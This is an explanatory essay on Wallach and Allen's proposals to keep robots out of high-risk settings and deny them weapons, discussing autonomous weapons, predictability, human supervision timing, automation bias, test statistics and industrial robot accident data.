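# Keeping Robots Out of High-Risk Settings and Denying Them Weapons

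## Where the proposal comes from and what it claims

Keeping robots out of high-risk settings and denying them weapons are two proposals for preventing robots from harming people. Both limit a robot's opportunities to act without changing its judgement, unlike attempts to teach robots ethics or build rules of conduct into them. The word "robot" covers any machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically on them, whether or not a person steers it. This includes robot vacuum cleaners and armed drones operated by crews on another continent.

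The two proposals come first in *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans*, a list that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen posted on their blog on 13 October 2008. Wallach was a writer on the ethics of technology affiliated with Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Allen was a professor of the history and philosophy of science at Indiana University. Their book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* was coming out that autumn. The list opens with the prediction that a computer or robot will sooner or later make a decision that causes a disaster, probably in circumstances its designers could not foresee.

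### Six strategies and their chances

Wallach and Allen estimated the likelihood of success for nearly every strategy. The first, "Keep them in stupid situations", meant that no computer or robot should ever face a choice where "the consequences of the machines actions can not be predicted in advance". They rated its chances "Extremely Low". The second was "Do not place dangerous weapons in the hands of computers and robots", which they judged "Too late". The other four would change the machine itself, by programming it with rules such as the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, programming it with one overriding principle such as the greatest good for the greatest number, educating it like a child, or building in empathy and emotion. They rated rules and principles "Moderate" and education "Promising", so the two restrictions had the worst prospects on the list.

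The reasons behind those verdicts bear on whether anyone would adopt the restrictions, not on whether the restrictions would protect people. Wallach and Allen pointed out that engineers were already building systems whose actions they could not always predict. Consumers, industry and governments wanted machines for many different tasks, and businesses would keep expanding their products to meet that demand. Carrying out the strategy would mean immediately halting the development of computers and robots. As for weapons, cruise missiles and Predator drones already existed, a robotic cannon had killed nine South African soldiers the year before, and military planners saw robot soldiers as a way to reduce human soldiers' deaths. None of this shows that a confined or unarmed robot is as dangerous as a roaming or armed one, and the South African accident, if anything, suggests that it is less dangerous.

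The verdicts also depend on how strictly one reads the strategies. "All computers and robots" and "never" set a standard that no industry could meet. A weaker version, in which a particular robot works only in places it can cope with, is much more ordinary. Wallach and Allen expected computer scientists to spend the next five to ten years building machines for "relatively limited contexts", such as medical applications and service robots in the home, and they granted that programmed rules can work for robots confined in this way. They also weakened the restriction on weapons, writing that it was too late to stop people building robot weapons but perhaps not too late to restrict which weapons robots carry or the situations in which anyone may use them. This fallback takes up only half a sentence in the original, but it is much more practical than the heading above it.

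Wallach told a blogger, who recorded the remark in *Six ways to build robots that do humans no harm* (2008), that he had written the list to direct attention to his book with Allen, *Moral Machines* (2008). The book's argument depends on restrictions failing. In the introduction, Wallach and Allen mention critics who would give up potentially dangerous technologies altogether, and reply that "market and political forces will prevail". Because they don't expect the machines to be held back, they call for "functional morality", a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges, in place of "operational morality", where designers and users do all the moral thinking. The list's low marks for restriction support that argument, which is a reason to treat them with some caution.

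Later events were a little awkward for the argument, because moral machines barely appeared. Years later, in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Wallach said that nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that could make moral judgements until a program called Delphi, and Allen recalled that Delphi disapproved of mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children. Wallach had also returned to the strategy he had marked "Too late". In February 2012 he drafted a US presidential order declaring that autonomous weapons capable of initiating lethal force violate the laws of armed conflict. He said in *Killer robots are coming next* (2015), a book extract in Salon, that it attracted only modest support. "Too late" has held up well as a prediction of what armies would build. By December 2026 the Pentagon was setting deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent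 (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

The phrase "low-risk" comes from *New Scientist*, where Tom Simonite adapted Wallach and Allen's text in November 2008. His headings, which *Six ways to build robots that do humans no harm* reproduces, changed "stupid situations" to "low-risk situations" and "dangerous weapons" to "weapons". The first change alters the meaning. Wallach and Allen call a situation "stupid" when people can predict the results of the machine's decisions. "Low-risk" introduces the question of how bad the results might be, and doesn't specify who bears the risk.

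That last gap causes confusion because "high-risk" can mean two things. It can mean high-stakes, where a robot's mistake could seriously hurt people, or hazardous, where the work is dangerous to whoever does it, which is why someone sends a robot. The proposal to keep robots out of high-risk settings makes sense only for high-stakes ones. Keeping robots out of hazardous settings would give up one of the best reasons for having them.

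Take a robot clearing mines in an empty field. The field is about as hazardous as a workplace gets, and the stakes are low, since a blunder destroys the robot and nobody else is there. The proposal has no quarrel with this machine. (The stakes do rise once the field reopens. If the robot has missed a mine, somebody may walk on it, so a person should check the work before letting the public in.)

A robot in a nursery is the reverse case. The room poses no danger to an adult carer, so no robot is needed to protect the carer, but a robot that drops or crushes something there may hurt a child. Wallach and Allen anticipated this kind of setting in the introduction to *Moral Machines*. They wrote that home and service robots were leaving the controlled industrial sites where only trained workers came into contact with them.

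A town street where an armed robot might be used is high-risk in two senses. It is hazardous for the soldier whom the robot would replace, and it is high-stakes for the people who live there. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different dangers, because military planners who want the robot in the street point to the danger to the soldier, while people who want it kept out point to the danger to the residents. Both are describing the street correctly, so agreeing on a definition of "high-risk" will not settle whether the robot should be there.

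### Who decides when the weapon fires

The proposal to deny robots weapons is also ambiguous, because an armed robot's human crew may control much of what it does or almost none of it.

Under remote operation, a person steers the machine from a distance and decides when its weapon fires. The standard example is the Predator drone, and Sparrow (2009) wrote in *Predators or Plowshares?* that robotic weapons came of age with it. Officers, often thousands of miles away, judged whether a legitimate target was in view before authorising a missile strike. Human operators could still misperceive the surroundings. *Pilot Burnout Flying Predator Drones*, a post on Wallach and Allen's blog, reports a review of 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents by Anthony Tvaryanas, a US Air Force officer. Of the incidents that involved the crew, 57% were consistent with such errors. The post adds that these findings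 would probably encourage people to make drones more autonomous.

Supervised autonomy means that the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The US Navy's Phalanx, a shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles, works this way. As Wallach notes in the Salon extract, it can fire well before a crew could decide whether to, so the term overstates how much supervision there is.

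With full autonomy, a person launches the weapon and has no further part in deciding what it attacks. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator intervention. The definition expressly includes supervised systems, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows.

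These degrees describe how people use a machine at least as much as how engineers built it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as supervised by an operator who can step in, but its chief executive said in 2023 that in the field the operator makes the final call on every engagement. According to Just Security, a drone that could run a whole mission by itself reportedly works with a human approving each strike, and a change of policy could end that arrangement without any change to the hardware. US rules would not forbid this outright, because American policy does not contain the "human in the loop" requirement that officials often cite, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon already anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon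 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, though a Pentagon official insisted in the same report that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

"Do not give robots weapons" can mean two things. In 2008 Wallach and Allen counted the Predator among the robot weapons that already existed, so the restriction would cover any armed, uncrewed machine. By 2015 Wallach wrote that remotely controlled drones did not worry him, and he wanted a ban only on machines that choose a target and fire without a human decision. Armies would have to give up far less under the narrower restriction. But it would leave all the firepower on the battlefield, so evidence that unarmed robots do less damage does not automatically apply to it.

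### The argument in five premises

Wallach and Allen never set out the case for the two restrictions in full, having little reason to. To hold together, it needs something like the following:

1. Serious harm from robots comes from actions that nobody foresaw.
2. A limited setting makes a robot's actions easier to foresee and to watch.
3. Without weapons, an unforeseen action does less harm and leaves people time to stop it.
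4. The benefits that people give up are worth less than the harm they avoid.
5. Governments, armies and companies can keep to the restrictions.

Premise 1 is Wallach and Allen's opening forecast, slightly generalised. It does not cover malice, since a crew that deliberately bombs a house has foreseen what will happen. It also does not quite cover a case that Wallach describes in a later article, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Operators load explosives onto a Big Dog, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and send it by GPS to blow up a military outpost. While the robot is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot does what the operators programmed it to do, but they did not foresee the effect. The premise is therefore safer if "actions" includes the effects of those actions.

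Premises 2 and 3 fit a formula that Wallach put to diplomats in April 2016, at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. People often quantify risk, Wallach (2016) said in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, as

risk = probability of a bad event × its consequences.

Limiting the setting acts mainly on the probability, and taking away the weapon acts mainly on the consequences. If each restriction halved its own term, together they would cut the risk to a quarter, and if one of them did nothing, the other would still halve it. The case for restriction can therefore hold if premise 2 or premise 3 fails, but not if both do. Neither term has to reach zero, and industrial robots show that neither does, since they have injured and killed people while doing repetitive work, unarmed and mostly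 among trained staff.

Premise 4 is partly a value judgement, and Wallach and Allen disagreed with it. They thought the benefits of autonomous machines would most likely outweigh the disadvantages. The weightiest benefit is military. Even when arguing for a ban, Wallach called saving the lives of one's own soldiers "the most obvious moral good" of autonomous weapons.

The 2008 verdicts concern premise 5, and Wallach raises another difficulty with it in later work. Only a switch or a few lines of code may separate a weapon that waits for human approval from one that does not, and the weapon's owner could hide the change from an inspector or make it after the inspector leaves. A limit on munitions ought to be easier to check because, unlike software, a missile under a wing is visible. Wallach also doubts that a rule needs perfect obedience to be worth having. He observes that Iraq's and Syria's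 violations of the ban on chemical weapons did not lead other states to take them up.

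## What it means for a robot to be predictable, and to be monitorable

According to Premise 2, a robot's actions are easier to predict and monitor in a limited setting. A robot is predictable if the people responsible for it can say beforehand, within stated limits, what it will do and with what effects. It is monitorable if someone can see what it is doing and stop it before it does harm. Some machines have only one of these properties.

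### What predictability is not

The words "within stated limits" matter because a robot's predictability depends on its task and surroundings. Wallach told the diplomats in 2016 that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that everything else is predictable to a degree that could in theory be expressed as a probability. For weapons, he tied that degree to the task limits for which the system was designed. The same robot lawnmower can be highly predictable on a walled lawn and very unpredictable on a public footpath.

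A robot's predictability also depends on who is predicting its behaviour. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied autonomous weapons since 2013, and *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises its findings. The paper says that predictability varies with the surroundings and with people's capacity to understand the system, so it is not a static quality that everyone can measure in the same way. A technician who has worked beside a robot for a year, for example, can foresee things that a visitor can't.

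People often confuse predictability with reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, distinguishes the two in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), where reliability is a measure of how often a system fails. If a warehouse robot drops one parcel in a thousand, the manager knows roughly how many parcels will fall this month, but not which ones or whether they will hit someone. A system can also be unreliable but quite predictable, like a hoist that jams every other day but always holds its load safely.

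A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but this doesn't guarantee that people can predict what it will do. An image-recognition program with fixed settings will give the same answer to the same photograph every time, but nobody can be sure what it will answer for a photograph it has never processed, and a robot's camera almost never captures the same picture twice outdoors. A robot vacuum that turns in a random direction whenever it bumps into something is not deterministic, but it is as predictable as its owner needs it to be. The owner can't say where it will be in five minutes but knows it will be somewhere on the living-room floor.

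A machine is understandable if people can tell why it acted. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) pairs understandability with predictability: an AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. A system can have either property without the other. Suppose a robot arm always grips boxes by the left edge, for reasons that nobody can extract from the program it learned. The staff can predict the grip, but if somebody hands the arm a round box, past behaviour is a poor guide and they have no explanation to help them predict what the arm will do.

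### Knowing the kind of effect but not the target

An army that buries a well-made anti-personnel mine knows that enough weight on it will set it off nearly every time. The army doesn't know whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow will set it off, or when. In the ICRC's terms, the mine is predictable in a narrow sense, because people know how it works, but unpredictable in a broad sense, because they don't know what will result from laying it. The ICRC blames this broad unpredictability for the harm to civilians that led states to prohibit anti-personnel mines in 1997.

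The same is true of loitering weapons such as the Harpy, which circle until they detect a target. The user may be confident that the weapon will attack only a certain type of radar, but doesn't know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

This gap is the Red Cross's central problem with autonomous weapons, mainly for legal reasons. International humanitarian law requires people to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions, and these judgements depend on the circumstances of each attack. A soldier with a rifle can make them about the person in his sights. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period in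 which it is active. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and a strike. For example, a fighter who is a lawful target when the weapon is activated may be wounded or surrendering, and therefore legally protected, by the time it strikes.

When talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules, the Red Cross contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable trajectory, WFTV reported. The comparison slightly overstates how predictable a bullet's effects are. A soldier who fires through a doorway knows which doorway he is firing through and when, but he may not know who is behind it.

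Not knowing which particular target a weapon will hit isn't always dangerous, though. The crew of a ship with a Phalanx gun can't say beforehand which missile the gun will shoot down, but this is unlikely to trouble them, because any missile heading for the ship is a fair target and civilians are seldom in the way. Not knowing is dangerous when the possible targets differ in ways that matter and the person who activated the weapon has no say in which one it hits. The ICRC's own proposals partly reflect this, since they would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict many of those that target objects.

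Machine learning can also remove the narrow kind of predictability. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". The 2026 paper extends this concern to complex swarms, which can develop behaviour that nobody programmed into any single member. It says that people can describe a swarm's performance only through probability distributions, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

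That last step seems hasty. If Wallach is right, every weapon's behaviour is probabilistic, including artillery's, so needing probabilities to describe a weapon's behaviour can't by itself make the weapon indiscriminate. The spread of outcomes matters much more, and so does whether anyone has measured it by statistical testing.

### Seeing, understanding and stopping

To monitor a robot, someone must see what it is doing, understand what they see early enough to act on it, and have a means of stopping the robot. The ICRC's 2019 report lists similar requirements for supervised autonomy, which it calls "human-on-the-loop" control. The supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a permanent communication link. Any of these can fail on its own. The camera may point the wrong way, the screen may be too cluttered to read in a hurry, or the stop button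 may not work because the link has dropped.

Stopping a robot has to mean bringing it to a state in which it won't hurt anyone. A cart can stand still, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and probably has to land. A self-driving car that halts suddenly on a busy motorway may cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent. The 2019 report adds that switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know the current state of the aircraft.

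Since each step takes time, monitoring works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < time to harm.

A cart rolling at 2 metres per second towards a person 10 metres away will reach them in 5 seconds. Suppose the supervisor needs 1 second to notice the danger and 1 second to decide, the command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the brakes take 1 second to stop the cart. The total is 3.5 seconds, which leaves 1.5 to spare.

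If the command instead takes 3 seconds to arrive, the total is 6 seconds, and the supervisor fails to stop the cart in time. The command reaches the cart after 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 seconds, just as the cart reaches the person, so the brakes have not begun to work.

The rule is slightly stricter than it has to be, because a braking cart covers less ground than a cart at full speed. If it slows down steadily, it rolls 1 metre in its last second instead of 2, and the supervisor could then tolerate a link delay of just under 2.5 seconds, where the rule allows just under 2. A worse mistake is to forget that the supervisor's picture may also arrive late. With a 3-second delay in each direction, the total is 9 seconds, and even a supervisor with instantaneous reactions would be 2 seconds too late. (An enemy who jams the link makes the time to transmit infinite.)

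Weapons can leave an operator very little time to intervene. The 2019 report notes that air defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

### Four machines

Predictability and monitorability can occur in any combination:

| Machine | Can people predict it? | Can people monitor it? |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm behind a fence | Yes | Yes |
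| Landmine | Only in the narrow sense | No |
| Slow robot that is still learning, with a supervisor | No | Yes |
| Autonomous swarm | No | No |

The welding arm repeats movements that a programmer has fixed, and a worker can see it through the fence and cut the power. Nobody watches a landmine, and nobody can stop it once someone steps on it. A bullet is arguably a clearer example of something predictable that people can't monitor, because the landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense. The marksman knows where the bullet is going but can't call it back.

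The learning robot could be an arm on a wheeled base that moves at 10 centimetres per second while it learns to clear a table. It might head for a cup, a lamp or the supervisor, but a person standing 2 metres away has 20 seconds to press the stop button before it reaches them.

Slowing a robot down only partly makes up for not knowing what it will do. The ICRC points out that supervisors need some idea of what a system will do next in order to judge when to intervene. If any twitch of the arm could be the start of a mistake, the supervisor will either stop the robot constantly or get used to ignoring twitches. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a sensible precaution taken before a user study with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Before asking anyone to supervise Spot outdoors, the researchers let it run without human intervention to find out where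 its navigation broke down.

A swarm is hard to predict and hard to monitor. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between autonomous systems can create feedback loops and other unintended effects. One person can't follow several hundred robots at once, and a command to stop has to reach all of them. These difficulties aren't inevitable. A dozen slow robots moving shelves in a locked warehouse are also a swarm of sorts, and one switch could cut the power to all of them.

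The combination of predictability and monitorability matters to the case for restriction because each can partly make up for a lack of the other. A slow robot with a good stop button doesn't have to be very predictable. If a robot is too fast for anyone to stop, its supervisors can rely only on prediction.

### How well people supervise machines

The slow robot is safe only if its supervisor reacts in time. Some of the best evidence on reaction times comes from automated cars, where researchers measure how long drivers take to resume control. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), participants let an autopilot drive and began a distracting task about a minute before the car prompted them to take over. A countdown then gave them 4, 8 or 12 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel. The study used data from 37 people, a fairly ordinary number for this kind of experiment.

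*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of such experiments, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 seconds in another, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Urgent situations generally made drivers faster, and side tasks tended to make them slower, especially tasks that required thought.

If the cart's supervisor took 2.72 seconds to notice and decide, the total would be 2.72 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.22 seconds, and the person would be barely safe. If the supervisor took 19.79 seconds, the cart would reach the person long before the supervisor acted. The average also underestimates how long a supervisor might take, because many drivers are slower than the average and drivers in takeover experiments typically get a warning. A robot about to do something nobody foresaw will probably not sound an alarm first.

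People behave differently when they have to notice the trouble themselves. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and to send it a new waypoint when they thought it was in trouble. The robot's movements were recorded in advance, so everyone watched the same trouble develop. Each run contained a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage, and the researchers compared when each person intervened with the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds.

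The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate users and the 5 experienced ones, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Waiting is good judgement in an empty tunnel, where a needless interruption wastes exploring time and a stuck robot hurts nobody. It could be a bad habit near people, because it may take longer than the timing rule allows. However, five experienced operators are too few to settle much, and the tunnel people were watching affected when they stepped in more than their expertise did.

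Jiang and colleagues also made their participants' job easier by including a failure in every run and ending the run when the participant intervened. Real supervisors need to stay alert through hours when almost nothing happens, and four short runs can't measure that ability. Supervisors may also have other work to do. In the outdoor study with Spot, participants had to check the robot's object detections against camera images while supervising its route, which is closer to how an operator would spend the day.

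Even an alert supervisor may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If people supervising robots behave similarly, they will press the stop button less often than they should when each press means an hour of paperwork.

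Some evidence, however, suggests that people trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Automation bias, defined as switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, occurred at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often.

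This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment tested only whether people follow wrong recommendations. A robot's supervisor also has to catch problems that the system never flags, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias has led people to miss such problems in aviation and task monitoring.

Automation bias seems to depend heavily on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Trained robot operators who care about the result may therefore show less bias than the more alarming experiments suggest.

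An intervention can also go wrong even when the supervisor was right to intervene. *Body and Soul* tested this with an AI model, Astra, supervising a robot controller from Xiaomi. Working alone, the controller failed in 85 scenes. With Astra supervising, it completed 11 of the 29 scenes in which it had made a bad decision and 24 of the 50 in which it had carried out an action badly. But Astra also spoiled some tasks that the controller could do alone. In one case, which may have been a false alarm, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

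Every task lost in this way involved an intervention, and so did 46 of the 48 scenes that the controller failed both with and without Astra. *Body and Soul* (2026) traces the trouble to the corrective grasp, the retry or the handoff back to the controller. A human supervisor might do better or worse, but a robot is easier to monitor if the supervisor only has to stop it, because stopping a robot is much less demanding than repairing what it was doing and can fail in fewer ways.

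### Where the harm comes from

Better prediction and supervision help only with harm that people would have prevented if they had known about it in time. Premise 1, that serious harm from robots comes from actions nobody foresaw, is too strong as a general statement.

Predictability does not protect against deliberate misuse, because a gang that wanted to kill a rival would also prefer a more predictable drone. Before the Geneva conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, Anews reported.

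Other harm comes from breakdowns, for example when a hydraulic hose bursts and the robot's arm drops on someone. The engineers did not know when this hose would burst, but they knew that hoses sometimes burst, and they may have scheduled maintenance based on how often. This is a reliability problem, and such problems were familiar long before autonomous robots existed.

In the remaining cases, the machine works but the result still surprises the people responsible, as when Wallach's robot carries explosives to an outpost that has become a hospital. Wallach gives several reasons why complex systems fail: human error, design flaws, misjudged probabilities, "normal accidents" in which nobody does anything wrong, and "black swans", rare disasters that nobody had recognised as possible. Of these, only black swans are unforeseen by definition, and human error, as in the Predator crews' mishaps,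 is highly foreseeable.

The word "foresaw" is also ambiguous, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case, as with the landmine. When UNIDIR released a later report by Holland Michel, he said that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If failure is inevitable, then in one sense everybody has foreseen it. Spazian and colleagues call this the "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a failure they could not specifically anticipate, yet the fact that all autonomous systems fail is itself a reason to anticipate harm. In 2008, Wallach and Allen likewise foresaw a disaster in circumstances that the designers could not foresee.

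The case for restriction doesn't need premise 1 in its original form. A fence protects passers-by from a burst hose as well as from a bad decision, and an unarmed robot can't shoot anyone when it breaks down. The case can therefore rest on the weaker and more plausible claim that much of the serious harm from robots comes from effects that the people responsible either did not foresee or could not stop in time. This version covers breakdowns and surprises but still leaves out deliberate attacks, which is a large omission in war, because armies arm robots to do harm on purpose.

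## How limiting the setting makes a robot easier to predict

A robot in a limited setting meets fewer kinds of situation, so engineers can test a larger share of them before anyone relies on it. This should help if much of the harm from robots comes from effects that nobody foresaw or could stop in time. Wallach makes roughly this point in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, writing that designers and engineers can anticipate all the situations in simple applications.

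Limited settings also tend to have fewer people, who are usually the hardest things in a room to predict. There are also fewer people to hurt, so this lowers both terms in Wallach's formula for risk. Limited settings often change slowly too. If the shelves in a warehouse stay where they are, last month's tests still apply, whereas roadworks can change a street overnight.

Finally, nobody in a well-chosen setting is trying to make the robot fail. Dust settles on a warehouse's sensors more or less at random, but a thief will try one door after another until he finds the one with the broken sensor. An average failure rate is not much use for predicting how the robot will perform against him, because he can choose the situation in which it performs worst. This matters a great deal for armies, whose robots face opponents by definition.

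### Counting the situations

Suppose four conditions affect whether a hospital's delivery robot works properly: the lighting, the floor surface, the weight of the load and the number of people in the corridor. If each condition can take five values, the robot faces 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. Keeping the robot in one service corridor, where each condition has only two values, reduces this to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

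The engineers now have to decide how many trials to run for each combination. If the robot fails with probability p on any one trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the engineers need 3,000 clean trials for each combination, or 1,875,000 for the whole hospital and 48,000 for the service corridor. At one trial a minute, day and night, the hospital would take about three and a half years and the corridor 33 days.

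This arithmetic depends on several assumptions, and real tests often break them:

- No trial fails. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 4,700 trials for that combination instead of 3,000.
- The trials are independent. If the engineers run all 3,000 on one afternoon with one battery and one freshly mopped floor, they have learned much less than the number suggests.
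- The trials resemble real use, and the robot stays the same afterwards. Strictly speaking, a software update sends the count back to zero.
- The four conditions are the ones that matter. If the robot's real weakness is the smell of disinfectant on a sensor, nobody has tested for it.

Some bad combinations will also pass by luck. A combination whose true failure rate is slightly above 1 in 1,000 has nearly a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If every combination were like that, about 31 of the 625 would pass, compared with fewer than one of the 16.

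Engineers who care only about the overall failure rate don't need a separate guarantee for every combination. They can draw 3,000 trials at random from the robot's ordinary working days, and the rule of three will apply whether there are 16 combinations or 16 million. A wide setting therefore doesn't always need as many trials as the example implies. But a robot with a low overall failure rate can still be dangerous in a rare combination of conditions. Suppose that a wet floor, dim light, a heavy load and a crowd occur together on one trip in 10,000, and that the robot fails every time they do. 3,000 random trials would have a 74% chance of missing that combination entirely.

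Testing the conditions one at a time would also reduce the number of trials, but it would miss any interactions between them. Four conditions with five values each would need only 20 sets of trials, even in the whole hospital. There is some evidence that conditions do interact. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot arm whose controller had learned its movements from demonstrations. They made six kinds of change, such as moving the camera or altering the light, singly and then in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each case. If two changes each halve the success rate and don't interact, together they should cut it to a quarter. The arm consistently did worse under paired changes than multiplying the separate effects in this way would predict. They ran this test on only one controller, but it suggests that engineers can't safely skip the combinations, and that having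 fewer of them is therefore valuable.

### Fences around industrial robots

A traditional factory robot works in about as limited a setting as possible. It repeats heavy or dull work inside a cage or cell, people stay outside, and most of the conditions a tester would want to vary hardly change.

These robots have still killed people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in 26 years by searching the US government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 happened when a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the maintenance, 12 mention unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

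Only 10 of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or safety curtain, too few to conclude that most of these workers died inside the fence. Layne treats such counts as lower bounds because the descriptions were often short. The share that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, and he thinks fuller records may explain some of the rise.

In the first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. In 1984 an arm struck a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without first shutting down the power. In another case, an injection moulding machine started its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools.

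None of these accidents required the robot to do anything unusual. An engineer standing outside the cell could probably have predicted exactly where the arm would go next. But the setting had changed, because a person was in the cell and nobody had designed the robot's movements for that. And somebody will eventually have to go in for maintenance. Layne recommends enforcing the guarded area and, for any non-routine work, shutting the power down completely and locking it out, so that nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is inside.

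It is harder to say whether fences have reduced deaths. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed a similar trend, deaths per robot fell a lot. However, Layne didn't know how many robots American workers were exposed to, didn't compare fenced robots with unfenced ones, and believes his keyword search missed some deaths.

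Injuries are more common than deaths, and stationary robots cause most of them too. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, typically resulting in finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23.

South Korean accident figures are weak evidence against the case for restriction. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in which robots injured their operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them (96%) in manufacturing. Manufacturers used 89% of the robots, so the most controlled workplaces had slightly more than their share of the accidents. This may only mean that factory robots are stronger and need more maintenance than robots elsewhere, and the comparison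 rests on just 14 accidents outside manufacturing. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a controlled setting is safe, since a powerful arm can do a lot of damage in the few minutes when someone is within its reach.

### Keeping a distance without a fence

Collaborative robots, or "cobots", work next to people, so a permanent fence would defeat their purpose. One alternative is speed-and-separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the gap between the robot and the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the robot before the gap becomes too small.

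The size of the gap follows from simple physics. While the system is reacting and the robot is braking, the person may keep walking towards the robot, and the robot may keep moving towards the person. So

minimum gap = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + margin for error.

Suppose that a person walks briskly at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is moving at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds, covering 0.2 metres. With another 0.2 metres for measurement error, the gap has to be

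1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second and can stop within 0.1 seconds, the same calculation gives about 0.56 metres, so the person can come much closer. This is the supervisor's timing rule expressed as a distance, with a sensor in place of the supervisor.

The engineers assume the worst case, that the arm will head straight for the person, so they need to know only how fast it can move and how quickly it can stop. They don't have to predict what it will actually do, which is a big advantage if the controller has learned its movements and nobody can say for certain what it will do next.

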